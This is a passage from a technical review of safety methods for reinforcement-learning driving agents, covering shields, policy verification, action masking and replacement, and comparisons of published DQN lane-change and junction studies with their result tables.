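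The program splits the overview tree until it classifies every state correctly, so the translation is exact. The tree's small size depends on quantities that the researchers defined by hand, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. The largest version needs many nodes for special cases, such as moving into the rightmost lane and braking just in time. Rieder and colleagues report that one more hand-defined quantity for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but that finding it takes detailed knowledge of the problem.

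Even with a threshold of zero, the guarantee holds only for the modelled traffic. The two-lane models are deterministic, and the other vehicle never brakes. By the safe-distance formula, with a one-second reaction and braking at 8 m/s² for both, a car at 29 m/s behind one at 25 m/s needs 42.5 m, so 20 m would not be enough if the vehicle ahead braked hard. The model also has to match the simulator exactly. In the largest version, the researchers had to add the previous action to the state because highway-env uses it to determine the next speed. A few crashes still occurred during shielded training, which the researchers attribute to remaining inaccuracies in the model. A model of real traffic will contain more errors than this hand-built model of an open-source simulator.

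### Why the number of states limits the method

Going from two lanes to three, with variable speed, made the table 65 times as large and the computation about 70 times as long. The three-lane model tracks only two other vehicles, but a lane change can involve four. If a model distinguishes 100 distances and 10 speeds for each of these vehicles, there are 1,000 combinations for one vehicle, a million for two and a trillion for four. At the rate at which the largest highway shield was computed, about 4,600 entries per second, a trillion entries would take nearly seven years. Storing them at one byte each would take a terabyte.

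Pranger and Könighofer say the main limitation of their tool is that it handles only small models, because it stores every state individually. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents large groups of states with formulas.

The shield depends only on the rule and the traffic model, so the size of the neural network does not affect it. The designer can therefore reduce the number of states by leaving out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the route. Merging similar states reduces the number further but makes the shield stricter. In the two-lane example, using 10-metre cells halves the number of rows in the table, but when the left lane is free, the shield permits staying in lane only from 30 m instead of 25 m.

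Another option is to calculate the risk while driving, only for states the car could reach within the next few steps. This avoids the large table, but a short horizon can again permit an action that leaves the car with no safe action later. Reachable sets need no table because they work with continuous ranges of position and speed.

### Checking a finished policy

A shield has to work for any learner, but model checking can also test whether one trained network, with its current weights, ever breaks the rule. The network fixes the action in every state, so only the traffic's behaviour is uncertain, and the model checker calculates the probability that the car ever reaches an unsafe state. Pranger and Könighofer name COOL-MC and MoGym as tools that verify policies this way.

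In the two-lane example, suppose a trained network moves left when the left lane is free and the gap is at most three cells, and otherwise keeps its lane. The program follows every possible response of the traffic and finds a violation. At four cells with a free left lane, the car stays in its lane. The gap shrinks to two cells as another car fills the left lane, and then to zero. If the gap shrinks by two cells with probability 0.1 and a free left lane fills with probability 0.2, the risk from that state is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2%. A hundred simulated runs from that state would have an 82% chance of producing no crash. If the designer retrains the network and it now moves left at four cells, the same check finds no violation in any traffic the model allows.

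The check can include the network in two ways. The first is for the program to query the network once for each state of the model, which covers only the inputs it tried. The network might move left at 22 m and keep its lane at 24 m, although both distances fall in the four-cell row. The second way covers a whole range of inputs by having a solver prove that none of them gives a forbidden action the highest score. In a common type of network, each unit is either switched off or passes on a weighted sum, so a network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of on and off units. Solvers can rule out most of them in groups, but the effort still grows quickly with network size.

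The designer can instead train a decision tree to imitate the network and verify the tree. The policy in the example needs to test only whether the left lane is free and whether the gap is at most four cells. Each path through a tree covers a whole range of inputs, which makes the proof much easier. However, the proof applies only to the tree, so the car has to drive with the tree for the guarantee to hold. Even if the tree agrees with the network in 99% of situations, the network may choose a dangerous action in the remaining 1%. The trees of Rieder and colleagues avoid this problem because they copy a finite table, and a program can check every entry of the table against the tree.

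Verifying one policy takes less work than computing a shield, because the model checker follows only one action per state and skips states that the policy never reaches. The variety of traffic is still a problem, because if each of four neighbouring vehicles can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, every decision has 81 possible outcomes.

A policy verified in advance needs no extra computation on the road, but any change to its weights invalidates the proof, whereas a shield stays valid when the network changes. A verified policy also has no protection against traffic that the model left out. A check on every decision at least starts from the latest measured positions, and it can switch to a fail-safe manoeuvre if one is still available. Pranger and Könighofer describe a method that combines the two approaches by verifying the network first and then activating the shield only in the regions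 where the network might act unsafely.

Verification can also check whether the car will finish its task, which a safety shield does not guarantee. In the version of the two-lane example with a braking action, a car that stays behind the lorry forever never breaks the rule. Model checking the policy and the shield together would show that this car's probability of overtaking is zero.

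## Early simulation studies of filtered and unfiltered Q-networks

Between about 2017 and 2021, researchers tested Q-networks in traffic simulators with and without a safety check. The checks were much simpler than shields or reachable sets. Most either projected the surrounding cars forward at constant speed or compared gaps with closing speeds, and blocked any manoeuvre that came too close to another car. With the check, the car had no collisions during training in two studies, and it learned much faster than without the check in two others. The evidence on how well the filtered cars drove is weaker, because the traffic was scripted and the drivers they were compared with were often easy to beat.

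### Junctions with safety left to the reward

In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Isele, Rahimi and colleagues trained DQNs to cross junctions without traffic lights, and only the reward discouraged collisions. They compared the networks with their test vehicle's hand-written rule, which lets the car go only when the time to collision exceeds a threshold. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their speed.

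The researchers used five tasks in the SUMO simulator: a right turn, a left turn, a left turn across two lanes, a straight crossing, and a crossing of six lanes in dense traffic. The car started from a standstill and had 20 seconds to complete each task. The better of the two networks chose only between waiting and going, and could not stop once it had chosen to go. Its reward was +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. The researchers trained it on 250,000 simulated crossings per task, then tested it on 10,000 more.

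| Task | Arrived, rule | Arrived, DQN | Collisions, DQN | Average time, rule | Average time, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 99.61% | 99.96% | 0.04% | 6.46 s | 4.63 s |
| Left turn | 99.70% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 6.97 s | 5.24 s |
| Left turn, two lanes | 99.42% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 7.59 s | 5.40 s |
| Straight crossing | 99.91% | 99.78% | 0.01% | 6.19 s | 4.63 s |
| Six lanes, dense traffic | 39.20% | 98.46% | 0.84% | 12.55 s | 7.94 s |

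For each task, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that gave no collisions, so the rule never collided. They also tested lower thresholds, which allowed some collisions in exchange for speed, but the DQN still offered a better trade-off in every task. The rule did worst on the six-lane road because it often waited until the whole road was clear. A policy that acted at random reached its destination there in 29.9% of trials, not far behind the rule.

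The DQN's 84 collisions in 10,000 dense crossings are to be expected from its reward. Ignoring discounting, going immediately with a crash probability of p earns 1 − 11p on average, while waiting five seconds for a perfectly safe gap lowers the reward by 0.25. The network therefore earns more by going whenever p is below 2.3%. If no other gap will come before time runs out, it earns more by going even when p is 9%. Isele and colleagues attribute the few collisions to the coarse grid that represented traffic in the network's input. A finer grid might have prevented some of them, but the reward would still have favored taking some risk over waiting.

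Giving a second network more control over the car, by letting it accelerate, brake or hold its speed throughout the crossing, did not help. It needed a million simulated crossings per task and an extra input giving the time to collision, and it still collided in 1.37% of the dense crossings.

In a further test, objects beside the road hid some of the approaching cars. The network that could only wait or go now collided in 28% to 37% of trials, depending on the length of the obstruction. A version that could also creep forward for a better view collided in 4% to 7% and arrived in 93% to 96%. The rule, also allowed to creep, had no collisions but arrived in only 83% to 88%. The researchers had also doubled the traffic and stopped the other cars from braking, and these changes may explain some of the extra collisions.

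The networks also adapted poorly to new road layouts. One trained briefly on the single-lane left turn succeeded in 97.2% of straight crossings but only 60.7% of six-lane crossings.

### A mask built from predicted traffic

Two years later, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, put a filter in front of a similar network. The car could wait, or go with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². Before each decision, the program did the following:

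1. It predicted the path of every other car at constant speed.
2. It surrounded each car with a margin of 2 metres that grew with the square of time. The researchers had fitted this growth to measured prediction errors, aiming for six standard deviations.
3. It predicted the ego vehicle's own path for each of the three accelerations.
4. It removed every acceleration for which the ego vehicle's region would overlap another car's before the turn was complete.

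If no acceleration remained, the car waited.

The network trained on 20,000 simulated junction crossings in light traffic with a speed limit of 13.4 m/s, and there were no collisions. The mask prevented them, since an untrained network chooses more or less at random. Learning improved the quality of the crossings. The reward for a completed crossing was 0.1 × (d − 10), where d is the smallest distance in metres to any other car. After about 7,000 crossings, those with less than 10 metres to spare had disappeared, and distances around 20 metres had become more common. A hand-written rule with a wider fixed margin worked much worse because, unlike the network, it could not wait a little longer in sparse traffic and still take the first good gap in dense traffic.

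A second network was penalised whenever another car had to brake. It learned to pull out close behind a passing car, leaving as much room as possible for the next one. The two networks drove differently under the same mask, so with this kind of filter the designer can still choose what the car should optimise.

With the mask, more crossings ran out of time. Isele and colleagues could reduce these timeouts by raising the penalty for them from 1 to 5 or 10, although large penalties can disturb learning. They also started the 20-second clock only when the mask first permitted a crossing, so every trial included at least one chance to cross, whereas a car on a busy road might wait much longer for one.

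The mathematical guarantee is modest. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors, the probability that a value lies more than k standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k². The researchers halve this limit because only errors in one direction are dangerous, which is valid if the errors are symmetric. For six standard deviations, the limit is 1/72, or 1.4% per car. If the errors were normally distributed, the probability would be about one in a billion, but errors caused by a driver suddenly accelerating are not. The researchers state that their guarantee is weaker than those of formal methods and assumes that other drivers are not hostile. They acknowledge that the mask removes some safe actions, so the final policy may not be the best available.

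### Masked lane changes and the method of 2018

Mukadam, Cosgun and colleagues introduced Q-masking in *Tactical Decision Making for Lane Changing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their DQN had to reach a highway exit as quickly as possible. A mask hid the scores of forbidden manoeuvres, and the program then chose the remaining manoeuvre with the highest score. The study is better known for this technique than for its results. Yavas, Kumbasar and Ure object in *A New Approach for Tactical Decision Making in Lane Changing* (2020) that the study lacked a fair baseline and used a very simple simulator without difficult scenes.

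Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, replaced simple masking rules with formal safety verification. Their DQN chose lane changes on simulated highways with any number of lanes to keep the car as close as possible to a desired speed. It learned to do so without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based driver.

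Mirchevska and colleagues attribute the network's fast learning to its input of only 13 numbers. According to Yavas and colleagues, the design works for any number of lanes and vehicles, but a car that considers only adjacent lanes can miss a good route. Suppose it is stuck in the right lane, the middle lane is slightly slower and the left lane is empty. The car stays where it is because moving to the middle lane brings no gain by itself, even though two lane changes would free it.

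Later papers classify this method differently. Kalweit and colleagues group it with Q-masking as a filter at decision time, meaning that the learning target still counts forbidden actions. Other work calls it action masking. Yavas and colleagues describe a loop in which the network proposes manoeuvres in order of preference until one passes the safety layer.

Under both of the last two descriptions, the car takes the permitted manoeuvre with the highest score. Neither specifies the learning target, which can include forbidden manoeuvres even if the car takes only permitted ones throughout training. According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, only safe actions are chosen "at any time", which fits both labels.

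The classification by Kalweit and colleagues probably deserves more weight, because Moritz Werling and Joschka Boedecker co-wrote both papers. Most likely, then, the check was on during training but the target was the ordinary one, although these accounts do not confirm this. If that is right, the car could train without collisions and still overvalue manoeuvres that lead towards forbidden ones, as in the example of the fork. Later experiments, including a re-test in 2026, compared this kind of method with alternatives.

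### A check that supplies another action

*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) used action replacement rather than a mask, which removes actions from the available choices. The Ford study simulated a three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars placed within 250 metres of the ego vehicle. The network received 27 numbers describing the ego vehicle and the six nearest vehicles. Once a second it chose one of 12 actions, each combining a lane choice with accelerating, holding speed, braking or braking hard.

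The check compares the gap to another car with the speed at which the gap is closing:

gap − 3 s × closing speed > 15 m

If the ego vehicle is faster than the car in front and fails this test, the check overrides the network. It brakes hard when the time to collision is 2 seconds or less, brakes gently between 2 and 3 seconds, and otherwise holds speed. For a lane change, the check also covers the cars ahead and behind in the target lane, and it can abort the five-second manoeuvre at any point.

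This check is much weaker than a proof of safety. Suppose the ego vehicle is 16 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 30 m/s. The gap is not closing, so the situation passes the check. The car ahead then brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest braking in the simulation, and the ego vehicle does the same one second later. By then the gap has shrunk to 14 metres and is closing at 4 m/s, so the cars collide three and a half seconds later. In normal driving, the reward discouraged such small gaps by penalising any headway below 1.3 seconds, which is 39 metres at this speed.

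When the check replaced the network's chosen action, the program stored two records. One paired the rejected action with the collision reward and had no next state. The other recorded the replacement action and what followed. The learning target still took the maximum over all 12 actions, but the network learned low scores for rejected actions, so they were rarely the maximum. This has nearly the same effect as a constrained Q-update, provided that the collision reward is lower than any return the car could otherwise expect and that the network learns these scores accurately.

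With the check, the agent converged after nearly 2,000 episodes of at most 200 decisions each. Its average reward was −0.025 per decision, where 0 was the maximum. Without the check, the same algorithm never learned a decent policy and always ended in a collision.

Hoel's network learned without a filter to drive collision-free on a simulated highway, so that contrast does not show that DQNs need a filter to learn. Nageshrao and colleagues used a harsher training schedule, in which at least one decision in five stayed random. A full episode would include about 40 random decisions, 27 of them lane changes. Without a filter, many episodes would end early and leave the network with little experience of ordinary driving.

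In light traffic, the trained agent drove faster on average than a car-following controller, whether or not the controller had a hand-written lane-change rule. This advantage disappeared as traffic grew denser and lane changes became neither safe nor useful. The network still proposed unsafe actions after training. Retraining on these actions for another 30,000 episodes reduced the safety check's interventions but did not eliminate them, so the check was still needed.

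### A filter that still allowed collisions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, tested a similar filter on a simulated three-lane highway loop, 6,946 metres long, with up to 12 other cars. The DQN chose between staying in lane, moving left and moving right. The filter predicted the distance to each of the other cars on the assumption that they would keep their lane and speed. If any predicted distance fell below a threshold, the filter cancelled the manoeuvre and the car stayed in its lane. Each driver completed ten test laps.

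| Driver | Average speed | Lane changes per lap | Laps without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices with the filter | 44.59 mph | 152.6 | 6 of 10 |
| Hand-written rule | 45.22 mph | 8.4 | 6 of 10 |
| DQN | 46.16 mph | 37.4 | 2 of 10 |
| DQN with the filter | 46.99 mph | 8.8 | 8 of 10 |

Only the reward discouraged the plain DQN from colliding. The penalty for a collision was 10 points, and normal driving at 46 mph earned 0.84 per decision, so about twelve ordinary decisions were enough to offset a crash. With the filter, the car collided less, drove slightly faster and changed lanes about a quarter as often. It still collided on two laps out of ten, in less than 70 kilometres of driving. A filter that assumes constant speeds and treats staying in lane as safe cannot prevent a collision when another driver cuts in or brakes.

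Ten laps are too few to measure a collision rate. If 8 of 10 laps are collision-free, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Chance could easily explain the difference between 6 and 8 collision-free laps, but probably not the difference between 2 and 8.

The paper is also unclear about whether the plain DQN drove with the filter. It states that all four drivers used the same low-level corrector, the component that cancels dangerous manoeuvres. If so, filtering during driving cannot explain the gap between the two networks. The results suggest that the plain DQN had no filter, since it produced a third as many collision-free laps as random choices with the filter.

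### Safety feedback in the reward

The checks described so far block an action, but only some of them also train the network not to propose it. Yavas and colleagues built their method around this feedback. The network lost 1 point whenever the safety layer rejected a lane change. It earned 100 points for reaching the desired speed of 25 m/s, and lost 100 for a collision and 1 for every lane change. The safety layer, as simple as a blind-spot warning, rejected only changes into an occupied adjacent lane.

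The study tested Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines six later improvements, on simulated highways with three or four lanes. The baseline was MOBIL, a hand-written rule that changes lanes when doing so would increase the car's acceleration enough and would not make the car behind brake too hard. An episode counted as solved when the car reached its desired speed.

| Driver | Solved, 8 other cars | Solved, 20 other cars with sensor noise | Training steps needed |
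|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 96% | 82% | 1 million in both |
| Rainbow with safety layer and feedback | 99% | 92% | 200,000 and 250,000 |
| Double DQN | 70% | not tested | 1.5 million |
| MOBIL, timid settings | 83% | 72% | none |
| MOBIL, aggressive settings | 95% | 81% | none |

(The figure for the double DQN is puzzling, because the text of the paper gives its training length as one million steps.)

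With the safety layer and feedback, the network needed a fifth to a quarter of the training it needed without them. The faster run took 200,000 steps, or about 55 hours of simulated driving. The gain in solved episodes was largest in the harder traffic. Each percentage comes from 1,000 test episodes, so a gap of ten points is too large to come from a chance choice of test scenes. Chance variation between training runs could still explain part of it. The researchers trained with three random seeds but did not report the spread between them in the tables.

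The improvement could have come from the feedback, the safety layer or both, because the plain Rainbow agent had neither. Without the layer, an agent that changed into an occupied lane lost 100 points and the episode ended. With the layer, the feedback was a 1-point penalty and the episode continued, so the network collected more useful experience even apart from the penalty. Separating the two effects would require a third agent with the layer but no penalty. In theory, the penalty should not change the best policy here, because the car can always avoid it by proposing to keep its lane.

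### Scripted traffic, easy rivals and rare events

Each of these studies tested its network in the same simulator used for training, often with the same kinds of driver. A network can therefore learn habits that work only against the simulator's driver model. In the 2017 junction simulations by Isele and colleagues, other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and the researchers observed that their DQN could anticipate whether an oncoming car would have time to brake. The same decision could cause a crash if the other driver reacted later than the model.

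Scripted traffic can also make a short-horizon check look reliable, because the simulator leaves out some of the events that would make the check fail. In Nageshrao and colleagues' simulations, the surrounding cars never ran into the car ahead of them, so the ego vehicle could brake hard without being hit from behind by a car already following it.

A network's margin over a rule-based driver depends on how well the rule was tuned. In the quieter traffic tested by Yavas and colleagues, changing the MOBIL rule from timid to aggressive raised its success rate from 83% to 95%. The best network beat the aggressive version by 4 points and the timid version by 16. The 2017 junction study handled this problem better than most by testing its rule at a range of thresholds.

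Even thousands of trials provide little information about the rate of rare crashes. If a test produces no collisions in n independent trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The masked network's 20,000 crossings without a collision are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about three collisions per 20,000 crossings, and this bound applies only to junctions and drivers like those in the simulator.

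The collision rates also cannot be used to rank the methods, because one study counts collisions per crossing and another per lap of almost seven kilometres, and the traffic, action sets and rewards all differ. None of these experiments compared a constrained Q-update with a filter at decision time on the same road, so they could not measure the loss that the fork example predicts.

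## Experiments that compare ways of imposing the safety rule

In 2020, Kalweit and colleagues compared ways of imposing the safety rule, using four agents that learned from the same data in the SUMO simulator. Two later studies tested a wider range of methods, one on control tasks without traffic and the other, from 2026, on a simulated motorway. The 2026 study re-tested the lane-change method that Mirchevska and colleagues introduced in 2018.

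### Four agents trained on the same data

All four agents learned from the same fixed batch of 500,000 transitions and used the same Deep Sets network. They chose between keeping the lane, moving left and moving right, while SUMO's own controller handled speed and the distance to the car ahead. Training took 2.5 million gradient updates to the network's weights. The results are averages over 10 training runs, with 20 to 80 vehicles on the road during testing.

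The agents had to follow the rules described earlier: make no unsafe lane change, move right when there is room to drive there for ten seconds, and change lane at most twice in ten seconds. They handled these rules differently:

- The constrained DQN applied all the rules in its learning target and again when it chose an action.
- The filtered DQN learned from a reward for speed alone and applied the rules only at decision time.
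- The DQN with reward penalties lost a fixed amount for every lane change and a further amount, at every decision, for each lane to its right.
- The DQN with loss penalties learned from the speed reward, but its loss grew when it gave a high score to a forbidden action in the data.

Both penalty agents also drove with the safety filter on, so neither made an unsafe lane change. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a constrained update prevents more collisions than a penalty does. The penalty agents could differ from the constrained DQN only in speed, keeping right and comfort.

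The constrained DQN clearly performed best on those measures. It drove fast, obeyed every rule at every step and varied least between training runs. It also made the most use of the lane changes that the comfort rule allowed. The penalty agents varied widely from run to run. Kalweit and colleagues report that the other agents either stayed well below the desired speed or broke the rules very often.

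These rules are hard to reproduce with a pair of penalty weights. Suppose the car has a target speed of 30 m/s and makes a decision every two seconds. It has just overtaken a lorry, and the right lane is free for the next 12 seconds, so the rule requires it to move right. If the penalty for being one lane from the right is 0.05 per decision, staying left for those six decisions adds up to a penalty of 0.30. Moving right and back again incurs two lane-change penalties, so if each is above 0.15, the car will stay left and break the rule. Raising the lane penalty to 0.2 would bring it back to the right. But overtaking a lorry that travels at 24 m/s gains only 0.2 per decision, so the car would then stop overtaking such lorries.

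Kalweit and colleagues searched for good weights by trying 50 random settings for each penalty method. Each setting again gave either high speed with many violations or slow driving with few. To save computing time, they trained these trial agents for only 1.25 million gradient steps, half the length of the main training. They then kept the setting with the fewest violations, provided the car still changed lanes at all.

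The way the penalty weights were selected may have worsened the penalty agents' results. The weights that were best after half the training may not be the best after all of it, and selecting for the fewest violations favours agents that drive slowly. The constrained DQN has the advantage of having no such weights to tune, but a longer search might have narrowed the gap between it and the penalty agents.

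### The filtered agent that never changed lane

The filtered DQN did worst, staying in its starting lane in all its training runs. The fork example shows that a filter can make an agent lose some reward, but this agent lost the whole benefit of being able to change lanes, and Kalweit and colleagues do not explain why.

The comfort rule is a likely cause, because it limits predicted lane changes rather than actual ones. A network trained on speed alone is not penalized for changing lanes, so when two lanes are equally fast, tiny errors in its scores can send it back and forth. If it would change lanes at three of the next four decisions, the prediction for keeping the lane now still includes three lane changes. No action passes the rule, so the car drives straight on. The same thing happens at the next decision, so the car stays in its lane and the predicted changes never take place.

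If this explanation is right, the result mainly applies to rules that depend on the car's own future behaviour. A filter that only checks for collisions should not be expected to cause the same collapse. In the highD tests by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, for example, adding such a filter after training caused no measurable loss.

### Masking, replacement and projection without traffic

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection using the same safety check. For replacement, they tried both a random safe action and the action of a fail-safe controller.

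The two tasks were balancing a pendulum upright and making a simulated drone hover while random disturbances pushed it. The drone moved only in a vertical plane, so six numbers described its state. The researchers trained five learners ten times each: a DQN, PPO with a fixed set of actions, PPO with continuous actions, and two other methods for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. Every method used the same safe set, computed in advance.

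As expected from the proof, no agent with a check left the safe set, so the choice of method affected only how well the agents did the task. The pendulum task was too easy to reveal much difference between the methods, and the DQN scored between −0.07 and −0.09 with all of them. The differences were larger on the drone task. The table gives the average reward after training, where values closer to zero are better.

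| Method | DQN | PPO with a fixed menu |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a random safe action | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| The same, with a correction penalty | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Projection | −0.09 | −0.34 |
| The same, with a correction penalty | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Masking | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Replacement did best on average across the five learners. The poor result for masking is surprising, because Krasowski and colleagues define masking for a DQN to include the constrained Q-update. However, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the masked DQN, compared with 0.01 for the DQN with random replacement, so masking must have worked well in some cases and badly in others. With TD3, masking gave the best result of all.

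Exploration may explain part of the difference. The DQN in the drone task picked only 13.7% of its actions at random at the start of training, and 0.4% after the first 10,000 of its 200,000 steps. Random replacement adds exploration that masking does not, because it substitutes a random safe action whenever the DQN proposes an unsafe one.

Correction penalties gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions, both with replacement and with projection. For the DQN, they cut the share of corrected actions from 12% to zero with projection and from 10% to zero with the fail-safe controller. With random replacement, the DQN rarely needed correcting, and the penalty made no real difference. Projection can benefit most from a penalty because it can map several forbidden actions to the same safe action, which gives them all the same value. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.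 A penalty that grows with the size of the correction gives these actions different values, although even a constant penalty helped in this benchmark.

The results also support the earlier suggestion that storing the executed action suits off-policy learners. With random replacement, storing it lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 for PPO with a fixed menu, but only from −0.05 to −0.07 for the DQN.

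Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to transfer to real systems, because engineers often reduce a complicated system to a simple model plus a disturbance. The absence of violations should transfer wherever the model and the check are sound, but the ranking of the methods is much less certain to transfer. Projection needs a distance between actions, and there is no obvious distance between "change left" and "brake". Replacing a forbidden action with a random permitted one is harmless for a drone, which just gets a slightly different push, but a car whose lane change is forbidden might brake hard for no reason. A drone that hovers well also stays in the middle of its safe set, where the check rarely matters, whereas driving fast in dense traffic means using gaps close to the permitted minimum, so the check constantly restricts a good driver's choices.

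Their review of earlier work includes two comparisons from driving, with differing results. In Brosowsky and colleagues' study of adaptive cruise control, an agent with masking learned slightly faster than one with projection. In a 2022 study by Wang, the agent with masking reached its goal less often than the one with projection, but the masking agent could choose from only three actions, while the projection agent had a continuous range.

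### A reward machine and eleven networks

According to *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), no earlier study had used a realistic driving simulator to compare masks that respond to current traffic. Yan and colleagues came closer in June 2026 with a comparison in CARLA. Their own method has two unusual parts, a reward machine and eleven DQNs, only one of which controls the car at a time.

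A reward machine is a small automaton that moves between states as events occur and pays a reward that depends on these moves. It can remember progress through a task, for example by paying for the off-ramp only after the car has reached the lane next to it. The machine that Yan and colleagues use for ordinary driving has four states:

| State | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeping lane, safe distance to the car ahead | speed ÷ desired speed |
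| 2 | Keeping lane, too close to the car ahead | 0 |
| 3 | Changing lane, safe distance to all four neighbours | speed ÷ desired speed |
| 4 | Changing lane, too close to at least one neighbour | 0 |

The desired speed is normally the maximum of 10 m/s. It drops to the speed of the car ahead when that car is near and at least one of the four safe distances is not met. A car that follows another at 6 m/s because the next lane is blocked therefore earns 1 per step instead of 0.6, which reduces its incentive to force a lane change.

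This reward machine needs no memory because the current traffic and the target lane determine its state, so an ordinary formula with four cases would give the same reward. For merging and exiting, the researchers add a reward for completing each stage, which is closer to what reward machines are designed for.

The DQNs choose from four actions: faster, idle, slower and change lane. One network can choose any of them. Four networks each lack one action, and six each lack two, which makes eleven. At each step the program works as follows:

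1. The full network proposes its best action. If the safety table permits it, the car carries it out.
2. If not, the program asks the network that lacks this action.
3. If the table also forbids the second proposal, the program asks the network that lacks both rejected actions.
4. If that proposal fails too, the one remaining action is left.

For example, the full network may choose "faster" when the car ahead is too close. The table forbids this, so the network without "faster" chooses next. If it chooses "idle", which the table also forbids in that situation, the network with only "slower" and "change lane" chooses between braking and overtaking.

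The learning target differs from that of a constrained Q-update, which this method resembles. Each network takes the maximum over its own fixed list of actions, including any that the check would forbid in the next state. The full network's list contains all four actions, but its replay buffer holds only actions that passed the check. The scores of forbidden actions can therefore go uncorrected and still be used as the maximum.

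The smaller networks have a different problem, because a network without "change lane" scores every action as if the car could never change lane again. Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow vehicle, and slowing down for two seconds would let it move into a gap in the next lane. The network's score for slowing down is too low because it includes the lost speed but not the benefit of the later lane change.

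Yan and colleagues state that each network converges as Q-learning usually does, because the networks train independently. Even if so, each would converge to the value of always driving with its own list. But the car switches between lists from step to step, and none of the eleven networks estimates the value of doing that.

### Collisions avoided and exits missed

Yan and colleagues compared their method with five other learning systems in three tasks: driving on two lanes, merging from an on-ramp, and leaving by an off-ramp. Each episode lasted at most 320 steps of an eighth of a second, or 40 seconds. With expert takeover, a rule based on the Intelligent Driver Model overrides unsafe actions. The checked DQN, the researchers' version of the 2018 method, tries actions in order of their Q-values until one passes the check. One variant adds the "mapping" module from the new method, which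 adapts the check and the actions to different road layouts.

The table gives the results in ordinary traffic. "Safe" is the collision-free rate.

| Method | Two lanes, safe | Merging, safe | Merged | Exiting, safe | Exit taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 8.6% | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Lagrangian DQN | 96.9% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Expert takeover | 89.1% | 48.2% | 89.3% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
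| Checked DQN | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Checked DQN with mapping | 100% | 100% | 86.2% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| Gated DQNs with reward machine | 100% | 100% | 89.8% | 100% | 80.2% |

(A run can apparently count as merged even if it includes a collision, since expert takeover merged in 89.3% of runs but was collision-free in only 48.2%.)

On two lanes, the simple check was enough. The checked DQN had no collisions in training or testing, and its average reward was 213, against 218 for the new method. The plain DQN collided in every training episode, but this is weak evidence about what a DQN can achieve without a check, because it trained for only 17 hours of driving (500,000 steps of an eighth of a second). Hoel's agent needed about 110 hours before it stopped colliding.

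The Lagrangian DQN came close to the checked methods on two lanes but failed in the other tasks. Its collision rate went from 3.1% of runs in one task to 60% in another, because a penalty for danger has to suit the particular task.

The share of exits taken shows whether a safe method is also useful. Each method was tested on 1,000 episodes, so a collision-free rate of 99.7% means three collisions, and chance could easily explain the difference between three and none. The difference in exits taken is far too large to be due to chance. In more than half of its runs, the checked DQN avoided a collision but drove past the exit.

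That resembles the earlier motorway example, but the experiment does not show whether Q-values that ignore the rule were the cause. Adding the mapping module raised the share of exits from 42.3% to 50.2%, and the other 30 percentage points came from the reward machine and the gated networks together. Yan and colleagues cite the work that introduced the constrained Q-update, but they did not test an agent that uses it.

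Expert takeover can also keep the car safe but make it miss its exit. The Intelligent Driver Model controls only speed, so when it takes over, it can keep a distance from the car ahead but cannot steer towards the off-ramp. The choice of replacement action thus affects whether the car finishes its task as well as whether it crashes.

### When other drivers force a lane change

In a harder version of each task, cars in the adjacent lane could suddenly change lane when the ego vehicle came near. Aggressive drivers did so with a probability of 1 in 9, cautious drivers 1 in 27, and normal drivers never. With equal numbers of each type, about one car in twenty would change lane this way. The agents also trained in these conditions, so they were familiar with this traffic.

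| Method | Two lanes, safe | Merging, safe | Merged | Exiting, safe | Exit taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 5.0% | 62.0% | 73.7% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Lagrangian DQN | 37.9% | 48.7% | 81.7% | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| Expert takeover | 78.1% | 85.3% | 93.8% | 75.1% | 10.1% |
| Checked DQN | 38.0% | 89.7% | 95.6% | 66.6% | 53.4% |
| Checked DQN with mapping | 87.5% | 88.5% | 97.1% | 85.8% | 47.6% |
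| Gated DQNs with reward machine | 92.9% | 95.4% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 81.5% |

On two lanes, the checked DQN fell from 100% to 38.0%, no better than the Lagrangian method, while the new method fell only to 92.9%. Most of that advantage comes from the mapping rather than the reward machines or the eleven networks, because the checked DQN with mapping reached 87.5%.

The mapping module changes the check itself by treating a vehicle near the marking between two lanes as if it were in both, so the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from a car that is still cutting in. A vehicle counts as near when its closest corner is within 0.5 m of the marking. A car 2 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so it would reach this threshold after drifting 0.25 m, while a check based on the car's centre would not respond until it had moved 1.75 m. The module also determines which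 lane the ego vehicle should take if a gap closes while it is between lanes. The module made no clear difference in merging.

Yan and colleagues also removed one part of their method at a time, in the two-lane task with forced lane changes.

| Version | Safe in training | Safe in testing | Average test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 92.9% | 155 |
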